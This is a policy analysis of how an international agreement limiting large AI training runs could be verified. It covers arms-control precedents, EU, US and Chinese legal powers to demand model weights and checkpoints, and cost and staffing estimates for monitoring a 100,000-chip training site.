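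Inspections can go badly when evidence of violations is kept alongside other secrets, as happened in Iraq. After the Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had suspended its programmes, and senior US officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. In an AI company, the two kinds of secrets are even harder to separate, because the code that would expose a forbidden experiment may also contain the company's best training methods.

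Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Soviet inspectors once entered each other's military bases. However, the INF negotiations are a poor precedent for unlimited access. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept them itself, and the final treaty used narrower inspections, including the sensor at Votkinsk. But Soviet leaders came to believe that their military had exaggerated the danger of inspections. Governments might likewise decide that AI companies' secrets matter less than a slowdown.

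Coe and Vaynman's history also raises a problem for the argument that secrets leak anyway. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could see the ships under construction. If spies could see AI development as clearly, an agreement would hardly need inspectors. The best answer is that espionage can uncover things like a training method but cannot prove that no hidden run exists.

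A strict limit on training would reduce the harm from exposing training methods while it lasted, because a state could not use a rival's method in a large run without alerting inspectors. But states would keep the knowledge if the agreement collapsed. Collapse is a serious risk, since even the nuclear arms-control system that helped end the Cold War may be beyond repair, Perkovich warns in *No Losers*.

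### Daley's three warnings

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI as the first of three warnings. A computing cluster may serve customers, researchers and the military at once, so records that show whether a training run stayed below a limit could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and which sites support national security.

Daley also warns that better monitoring can help rivals spy. A series of harmless-looking totals may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring data. The rival can also keep the records and analyse them later with stronger AI.

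How much doubt to accept is a political judgement that technical evidence cannot settle. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement would face similar disputes over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

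These problems reinforce one another. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand stronger proof, and stronger proof requires more access. Daley wants to slow this cycle with "filterable" monitoring, which separates evidence of compliance from the host's secrets and lets the host audit what inspectors take. Before inspections begin, experts would test how much a system leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other data.

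Whole-lab inspection fails this requirement because an inspector who reads a company's messages to look for violations will also read about its next model. Daley does not accept trust in the inspector as a security measure. Choussat and Khoja reply that protection against such disclosure would be desirable but need not delay a slowdown. Daley concedes that recent research on limiting disclosure covered only six narrow tasks. Scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Daley therefore proposes short rounds of joint testing now, before governments commit to negotiating positions.

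For a first agreement between rivals, access on the Votkinsk model seems safer than opening whole laboratories. Inspectors could monitor a site's connections, receive a list of its computing jobs and make escorted visits. Software in a sealed room could search code and messages, and people would see the files only if the operator could not explain a discrepancy. Whole-lab inspection is better suited to a single country, where Choussat and Khoja expect governments could introduce it quickly. Experience there would show which records reveal violations and which mostly reveal secrets, so a later agreement could require less access.

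## Legal power to demand weights and move them across borders

Escorted visits and lists of computing jobs work only if the company that runs the site is required to cooperate. A treaty binds states, but private companies hold most of the weights that inspectors would want to examine. Each state therefore needs a domestic law that compels its companies to provide what the state has promised. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. This can take more than a year, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997 but had no US implementing act until October 1998.

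### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

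The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Before then, it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. As of May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet led to access to Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

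The official text of the Act now gives the Commission two relevant powers. *Article 91* lets it request the documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation includes details of the model's architecture, training process, data and computing resources. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk.

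Article 92 mentions access through an interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code, but does not mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access may include weights, source code, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers use it. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees are allowed to do. Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy classifies this as white-box access. The Commission sets the deadline and can make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

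The regulation provides for the Commission to access the weights, but not to keep a copy or pass one to another government. It also doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints or optimizer state, although a request for information under Article 91 might cover some training records. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of a law, so a company could argue in court that this one goes beyond Article 92 by including weights. That argument would probably fail because Article 92 is worded broadly.

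Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million. That should be enough to discourage a commercial developer, but not one whose government wants a run kept secret. These articles don't authorise anyone to enter a building by force or seize a server. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the European market, but that would not stop a training run in another country.

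The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, monitoring and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

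Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Lena considers access necessary but insufficient, because developers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these choices.

### Does the EU law reach a model in training?

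The European Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, and the duty to assess systemic risks applies throughout that lifecycle. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission expects developers to estimate the run's total compute before training starts, so the notice may be due before the run is finished.

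This notice contains little that an inspector could check. It must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. The notice may also come too late. At half their peak speed, 25,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine days, so a developer that made its estimate on the day training began could finish the run before the notice was due.

However, the Act does not cover research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, according to the text of Article 2(8) in the legal archive AGORA. Recital 25, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, extends the exclusion to the development of products. The European Commission also describes pre-release activities as outside the Act.

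A developer could therefore send the required notice and still refuse to hand over a checkpoint mid-run. The Commission could answer that a duty to give notice before training ends makes little sense if the Act does not apply until a model is released. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. Monitors working under an agreement that relied on the Act's current text would risk losing access to checkpoints in the first serious dispute.

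Unreleased models raise a similar problem. The European Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps the company with AI research might not count, although it could be the kind of model that a treaty on superintelligence is meant to control. Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

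The EU's thresholds don't match those in MIRI's draft either. A run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal under the draft but would not trigger the EU's notification rule. The Commission normally treats a company that modifies another's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 33 times the draft's limit on post-training.

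### American laws and voluntary agreements

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law also covers developers that have only begun to train a model above its 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so some duties can apply before a developer finishes its first such model.

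From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may need to examine a model, but an audit requirement does not entitle the state to a copy of the weights.

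The US government gets access to models by agreement. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which makes dangerous abilities easier to find.

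These evaluations show that companies will let officials test an unreleased model when they trust the institution, but not that officials could require it. CAISI had no permanent legal basis at the time, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes, and the companies took part voluntarily. CAISI is also a government body testing its own country's models, so the agreements are little evidence of whether the same companies would accept foreign inspectors.

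In a White House accord of 30 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment "during training and deployment", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. They also promised internal teams, outside auditors and oversight by independent board members. The accord leaves open whether these steps should become law.

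On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also meet by 31 January. None of these commitments involves handing weights to the government, but an auditor already inside the company when a run begins could be useful later, for example by witnessing the first hashes of the run's checkpoints.

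One bill would have gone much further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers that failed to comply would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Can officials demand weights? | Does it cover models in training? |
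|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, access for an evaluation | Notice can be due; access to checkpoints is disputed |
| California's SB 53 | No | Partly, through frameworks and reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No right to inspect checkpoints |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No right for the state to inspect checkpoints |
| CAISI agreements | No, companies volunteer access | Tests before release, but no announced access during a run |
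| White House accord | No | Yes, through the companies' own controls |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | Yes, its definition of a developer includes those starting a run |

### Warrants

An American law that demanded checkpoints would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as individuals from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner objects. The standard for this warrant is lower than for a criminal search, because a judge can issue it without evidence of a violation if the agency chose the site under a general plan based on neutral criteria.

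The random draws that verifiers use to select chips and training segments fit this standard well. An inspection based on a secret intelligence tip would be harder to justify, because the judge would need to know why the agency had singled out that company.

The recipient of a demand for files must also have a chance to object. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that punished hotels for refusing to show police their guest registers on the spot, because the hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The Court makes exceptions for closely regulated industries, but by then it had recognised only four, including mining and firearms dealing. Congress might make AI a fifth by licensing large training runs, but a treaty should not depend on Congress doing so.

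Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the government first asks the owner for consent to an inspection. If the owner refuses, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection.

This makes the most urgent inspections the hardest to carry out against an owner's will. The rival state may have to reveal its evidence to an American judge, who may not find it sufficient. An AI agreement could reduce the problem by giving inspectors routine access to randomly selected checkpoints from every declared run, so that they would seldom need to accuse anyone. This would help less with a suspected undeclared site, where inspectors have no list of checkpoints to draw from.

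### Trade secrets and compensation

Weights are valuable because competitors don't have them, so a company would probably claim them as a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses or uses a secret after promising to keep it confidential. But the government owed nothing for data Monsanto submitted when the law already stated how the government might use it, because Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products.

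A government would therefore be in a stronger position if it made access to checkpoints a condition of permission to train than if it demanded them later. MIRI's draft already requires approval for runs in the monitored range. The comparison with pesticides isn't perfect, since AI companies can currently train large models without permission and might argue that the new condition takes away something they already had. Companies would be most likely to bring claims over models trained before the law took effect.

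The European rules protect secrets by imposing duties on the people who handle them. Experts whom the Commission appoints must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security. The Commission examines their ties with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. A company can object that an expert isn't independent, but it can't veto the appointment. This arrangement works because the company and the Commission answer to the same court. In a treaty between rivals, each side would probably want the right to reject individual inspectors, as the INF Treaty allowed.

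### Export controls

An inspector might receive an illegal export even without taking anything away. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, and a visual inspection that reveals the technology or code can count as a release. If training code were controlled, showing it to a Chinese inspector on a screen in California could therefore require a licence.

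In January 2025, the Department of Commerce issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In May 2025, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department can introduce new controls by regulation, without an act of Congress, so an agreement that depended on the absence of such controls could fail whenever the rules changed.

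US export regulations contain a licence exception, GOV, that covers certain exports for international nuclear safeguards and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A similar exception could cover AI inspectors, their equipment and the files they need. It would have to specify the permitted sites and uses, because a general permission to send weights to a rival state would defeat the purpose of export controls.

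When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required that no sample collected in the United States be sent to a foreign laboratory. The Senate is unlikely to be more permissive about sending a frontier model abroad, which is another reason to examine checkpoints in a sealed room at the operator's site.

The sealed room avoids most exports, because only hashes and verdicts leave it. But the verifier's own computer would read the weights inside the room, and regulators might treat that as a release to a foreign state. The implementing law should state that such access is not a release, provided the room and its equipment meet the agreed standard.

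### Chinese law

In China, Article 19 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) already requires providers to cooperate with official inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give the authorities necessary technical support. As in the EU, development is partly exempt, because Article 2 excludes organisations that develop generative AI but don't offer it to the public in mainland China.

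In China, the power to demand weights and move them across borders belongs to government officials. Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) prohibits organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval. An international inspection agency might not be such a body, but other rules require security assessments before important data leaves the country. Under Article 36, China handles foreign requests for data in line with its laws and treaties, so an international agreement could provide the basis for approval.

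China's Law on Guarding State Secrets is a bigger obstacle. State secrets can include scientific and technological matters, and sending them abroad without approval is illegal. The authorities could classify a training run or its data centre, and an employee might then commit a crime by answering an inspector's question. China would need to give inspectors and the people who work with them explicit legal protection.

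Beijing has also objected to monitoring built into foreign chips. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and asked Nvidia to explain possible back doors. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The episode concerned features that one country might impose on another, and China could react differently to devices it had helped design. Still, the episode is a reason to prefer equipment that both sides can check, like the network taps of Cankaya and colleagues.

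### Classified projects

Governments can keep their own AI work outside ordinary law. The EU AI Act exempts it, and the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If a state could exempt a training run from monitoring by classifying it, classification would be an obvious way to hide a prohibited run.

Scher and colleagues accept the leakage of sensitive information as one of the drawbacks of verification, but governments may not. A possible compromise is to apply network taps and limits on training at classified sites as elsewhere, but give inspectors only a verdict from a sealed room and not let them question staff or query the model. If a state refused even this, it would have to keep its large training runs at other sites and accept caps on the links between chips at the classified one.

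### What a workable clause must settle

A clause on checkpoints should cover every run above the threshold, whatever its purpose and whether or not anyone plans to release the model. Earlier training that the run builds on should count toward the threshold. There should also be a way to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. In the EU, the Commission can adjust the thresholds through delegated acts, without a new law.

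The duty should begin with the first saved checkpoint and continue through post-training. The clause must also define a checkpoint as the full saved training state, not only the weights.

Deadlines need to be short. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can wait up to 108 hours after a challenge inspection team arrives at the point of entry before giving it access within the site. In that time, a thousand H100s at half speed would complete about a fifth of a 10²⁴ FLOP run. Even a 14 TB checkpoint can reach a room at the same site within hours, so a deadline of 24 hours seems reasonable. The company could get an extension for a technical fault, as the European rules allow on a reasoned request, but the run should stop until the file arrives.

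A company should be able to refuse only on narrow grounds, such as a request for a run that the agreement doesn't cover or a room that fails its security check. A government will want to keep the right to refuse for national security, as the United States did under the chemical weapons act. The clause can require that, if a government invokes this right, the run stays paused until the two sides agree on another way to resolve the doubt.

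Courts work too slowly for disputes about a run in progress. Before the Commission can fine an AI company, it must give the company at least 21 days to comment on its preliminary findings, and a thousand H100s could finish the whole example run in 23 days. The parties could therefore require the operator to place a requested checkpoint immediately in storage that both sides seal, and have a standing panel decide within, say, three days whether inspectors may examine it. In the United States, a judge might also have to review the order, but an order to preserve a file is less intrusive than an order to reveal it.

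The panel needs a neutral member, or it would reproduce the disagreement between the two governments. It also needs a limit on how often each side can bring a dispute, because either side could otherwise delay the other's training run with repeated challenges. A right to a fixed number of checks each year, like the American inspectors' right to open eight canisters at Votkinsk, would give each side a reason to use its challenges carefully.

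The clause must also specify who pays if a checkpoint leaks. Under the chemical weapons act, a company can sue the US government for property taken or damage caused by inspectors, including international ones, so it doesn't have to pursue a foreign state or an agency with legal immunity. The government then tries to recover the money from those responsible. For AI, each host state could compensate its own companies in the same way, then bring a claim against the inspecting side under the treaty.

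Proving the source of a leak would be difficult, because a stolen copy of the weights looks the same whether it came from the inspectors' room or the company's own servers. Records of who opened the file would help. The EU's power to switch off a company's logging protects the secrecy of tests but removes some of that evidence, so a neutral party should keep a sealed log. The parties would also have to agree in advance on the compensation for a leak, or at least on a formula for calculating it. The cost of the training run is the easiest figure to establish, but it could be far below what the company loses when a competitor gets the model.

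## Equipment, staff and time needed to monitor one large run

A legal right to examine checkpoints achieves little at a site without network taps, a sealed room or resident inspectors. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes what a monitored site would contain, but gives few quantities. Published prices supply many of the missing figures for an example run.

### The equipment for 100,000 chips

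Suppose an operator trains a model with a trillion parameters on 100,000 H100s for 30 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train on 17 trillion tokens. If each training step takes ten seconds, the run has about 259,000 steps. Cankaya compares a site with 200,000 chips to xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion. At the same cost per chip, the site in this example would cost about $4.65 billion.

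| Item | Quantity | Upfront cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taps at the site boundary | 75 processing devices, 150 optical transceivers | $0.4 million |
| Taps on the links to storage | 0.3–0.5% of the site's cost | $14–23 million |
| Taps on the optical links between chips | 0.2–1.5% of the site's cost | $9–70 million |
| Shielding, filters and jammers | About 195 groups of eight racks | $7–29 million |
| Power meters | 72 | $0.7 million |
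| Hard drives for checkpoints | 20 PB | $0.4 million |
| Sealed room | Nine racks with 576 AI chips | $27 million |
| Total | | About $60–150 million |

The boundary figure is half of Cankaya's estimate for 200,000 chips that serve customers. That estimate allows for a hundred times the expected traffic, and a training site would probably need less. At 4 bytes per token, the whole dataset is 68 TB, which a connection of 26 MB per second could deliver within the 30 days.

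Other rows depend on rougher assumptions. The shielding row applies MIRI's price per group of eight racks and assumes 64 chips in each rack. The number of meters is based on the Meta data centre, which has 60 main switchboards for 83,000 chips, but the price of $10,000 per meter is a guess. The drives cost about €18 per terabyte, the price in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate for storing traffic. The chips in the sealed room cost as much as those in the main halls, about $46,500 each, including their share of the building and networks.

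The total is 1.3 to 3.2 per cent of the site's cost. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets a target of less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1. Without the taps between chips, the upper end would fall to about $80 million. But the table omits development, installation and the special construction of the sealed room, so monitoring the first site would cost considerably more.

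### A larger sealed room for training

The working paper suggests that a sealed room might need only three racks. That may be enough to re-run a chatbot's answers, but not a training step of the example model. The full training state is 14 TB and an H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, so each of the room's three computers would need at least 175 chips to hold it. At 64 chips per rack, each computer would need three racks, making nine in total.

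One training step uses 278 chip-hours. A computer with 192 chips could repeat it in about 87 minutes if it worked as efficiently as the original cluster. Repeating 300 randomly chosen steps, enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator that falsified 1 per cent of them, would take 18 days. The same chance of catching one that falsified 0.1 per cent would require repeating 3,000 steps, which would take six months.

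These times could be much longer if one side used a different type of chip. Its software would then have to imitate the rounding of the original chips, and the working paper's program for doing this is not yet optimised. A tenfold slowdown would extend the 18 days to six months.

The verifier can choose any step only if the training state from the start of that step still exists. One solution is for the operator to commit to its state after every step and keep the previous state until a random draw decides whether to save it. For each sampled step, the room must store the 14 TB state from the start and the 2 TB of weights from the end, so 300 steps need about 4.8 PB. The 20 PB in the table covers these files and another 14 PB for a thousand regular checkpoints.

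### Inspectors and communications

The INF Treaty allowed 30 resident inspectors at a missile plant, and the same number is a reasonable guess for this site. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so posts at the entrance, the sealed room and the alarm desk would need 15 inspectors. The other 15 would check equipment and follow up discrepancies. At an assumed $300,000 per person per year, all 30 would cost $9 million a year. The operator would also need escorts, and might insist that inspection teams include people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

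Inspectors would first count the chips. If two inspectors need five minutes to open a server with eight chips and record its serial numbers, ten pairs could check all 12,500 servers in about 13 working days. Later visits could check random samples.

The connection to the verifier doesn't need to be fast. If the storage taps hash all 14 PB of regular checkpoints in groups of 100 packets of 1,500 bytes each, the hashes would total about 3 TB, which a link of about 9 megabits per second could carry during the run. Securing the connection is harder than making it fast enough. The working paper doesn't settle where to put the verifier's receiving equipment, but suggests a place near or inside the operator's site. The taps could also sign a running summary of all earlier hashes, so that the verifier would notice if the operator dropped some in transit.

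### What engineers have built

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot in Sheffield, which checks inference by combining network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, a method that re-runs a model's answers and tolerates small rounding differences. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention an earlier prototype of physical taps by another developer, Ulyssean, in 2025.

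Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to test monitoring devices against attack. Lucid is fitting the devices to two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute. The devices should show where the chips are, whether their work matches a declared list of jobs, and which model they have loaded. The institute's experts will try to defeat the devices while the servers do real work. Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance, and the results will be published even if the devices fail.

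The project will run for 18 months. Its targets include detecting chips that someone has moved without permission, detecting traffic above an agreed limit, and estimating computation from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error would be far too large for the example site, where it would equal the output of 10,000 chips, enough to complete 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. Lucid Computing itself says that the system is short of treaty grade and that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem. The hardest parts are handling so many devices and proving that each is correctly installed.

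Amodo has also published a progress report on 17 engineering tasks for Plan A's approach, in which taps record traffic and inspectors re-run samples of it. Lucid and *Fides* (2026), an open-source software testbed, give these grades from it:

| Grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Active | Algorithms for re-running; workarounds for inference that is not exactly reproducible |
| Not started | New types of tap and bandwidth limits; exactly reproducible inference software; reproducible network traffic; independent attacks on re-running |
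| Not on track | Security of the re-running servers; reporting of results; proof of correct tap installation; physical security and audits; devices that remove hidden messages |
| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

The algorithms have advanced further than the work of turning them into a secure installation. The tasks also mostly concern inference. A training site needs larger equipment because the boundary may have to enclose the whole cluster instead of a few hundred chips. If it doesn't, the verifier has to tap the much faster links that carry gradients and checkpoints. *Fides* implements software versions of several tasks but tests them on simulated records of chip activity.

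### Money and government programmes

Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on this technology. Developers have spent less than £15 million in total on verification for international agreements, perhaps only £5 million to £10 million. Milton runs Amodo and would benefit from more funding, but even £15 million is well below the cost of equipping the example site.

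Milton wants the UK's AI Security Institute to set up a verification team, fund outside groups and host joint experiments with companies and other governments. Milton thinks a £10 million project would put Britain at the forefront of the field. As a precedent, the British government held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1990 to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Both are proposals, and the public money in Lucid's testbed funds a much smaller effort.

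### Six layers of verification

Some forms of verification need little new technology. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and divided the options into six layers:

| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Could leave the smallest margin of error | Unsolved security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Developers could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
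| Power meters and other analogue sensors | Developers could add them to existing chips | Probably need separate trusted computers to analyse the data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready to use | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depend on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | One state can act alone | Other states find the evidence hard to check |

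According to Baker and colleagues, a complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, and several together would make up for one another's failures. If two independent layers each missed 30 per cent of violations, together they would miss only 9 per cent. But the layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors may rely on the same trusted computers for analysis, so one successful attack could defeat both. A government that intimidates its employees weakens both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

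The layers based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### What could start with inspectors and paper records

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that inspectors could begin immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips left the building. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds checks for tampering and audits of the site's security. Inspectors could also compare purchase records, cable plans, electricity bills and job lists, and interview the staff who wrote them.

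Commitments don't need new hardware either. The operator can calculate the root of a hash tree with ordinary software, and an inspector can write it down as 64 characters.

Inspectors need equipment to check whether the list of checkpoints is complete and whether the training took place. Boundary taps require a device that neither side can misuse, though its parts are already on sale. Reliably re-running a rival's training requires the sealed room. Taps on the links to storage will work only if the optical signal is strong enough to split, which must be tested.

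### Estimates of when the equipment will be ready

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a tamper-resistant processor would take less than two years to develop. If work had begun then, a tested design would be due before November 2026. In April 2026, Ansari still rated the approach as needing research, so it will probably take longer. The field has so few engineers that the slow progress may be due as much to a shortage of money as to technical difficulty. Scher and Thiergart's confidence in limits on the links between chips has held up better, since Amodo has built a prototype and so have Sarbakysh and Moskvin.

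In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed designing or finding suitable taps as an open problem. Cankaya has since found commercial hardware for less than $10,000 a unit that could do much of what the taps need to do. Baker and colleagues also listed small computing clusters that both sides can secure, which still exist only as designs. Harack and colleagues argued in 2025 that early research would make later verification cheaper.

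In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander put the monitoring technology one to two years away, between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Amodo's grades make the earlier date doubtful. AI systems might speed up the software tasks, but people still have to install taps, guard rooms and negotiate procedures. Cankaya's working paper requires a design that can be deployed within weeks or months, but it doesn't forecast when that design will be finished.

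Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for the sealed room but will probably take longer to develop. The 36 months that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give for a usable prototype would end in mid-2029. Training is harder to prove than inference. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports fast progress on proofs of inference, and describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

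### The order of building

The parts depend on one another, so inspectors should put them in place in this order:

1. **Count the chips.** Without an inventory, the verifier doesn't know how many chip-hours the operator has to explain. A perfect set of checkpoints would then show nothing about the rest of the fleet.
2. **Close the site boundary.** Inspectors trace every cable and block or monitor every route out of the building. Until they finish, the operator can send data around the taps.
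3. **Start the taps and commitments.** They have to work before the first training step, because nobody can create trustworthy fingerprints of past traffic afterwards.
4. **Open the sealed room.** Its computers can now compare checkpoints with the fingerprints and repeat samples of the training.
5. **Test the models.** The results count only once the earlier steps have tied the tested weights to the declared run.

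Plan A follows a similar order for whole countries, controlling and tracing chips before auditing data centres. Scher and colleagues also propose introducing their agreement in stages.

Engineers can work on several steps at once. The taps only collect evidence, so the sealed room could open months after the run begins, provided the operator keeps the records. But if checks in the room later revealed a forbidden run, the operator would already have had months to use the model. An agreement could therefore allow only inference until the room is working.

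A run that is already under way when the agreement takes effect needs a special rule. Its early checkpoints have no independent fingerprints, so the operator could have replaced them. Inspectors could fingerprint the current checkpoint and verify the training that follows, but for the FLOP already used they would have to rely on the operator's figure or assume the maximum the chips could have performed.

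Before a treaty relies on this equipment, both sides also need to test it on permitted work and record how often it raises false alarms. Cankaya's working paper warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, and that deterrence would weaken if the operator could explain away every mismatch as a fault. The two governments therefore have to agree in advance on how to investigate a failed hash and decide whether it resulted from error or intent. They could start negotiating that procedure while inspectors are still counting chips.
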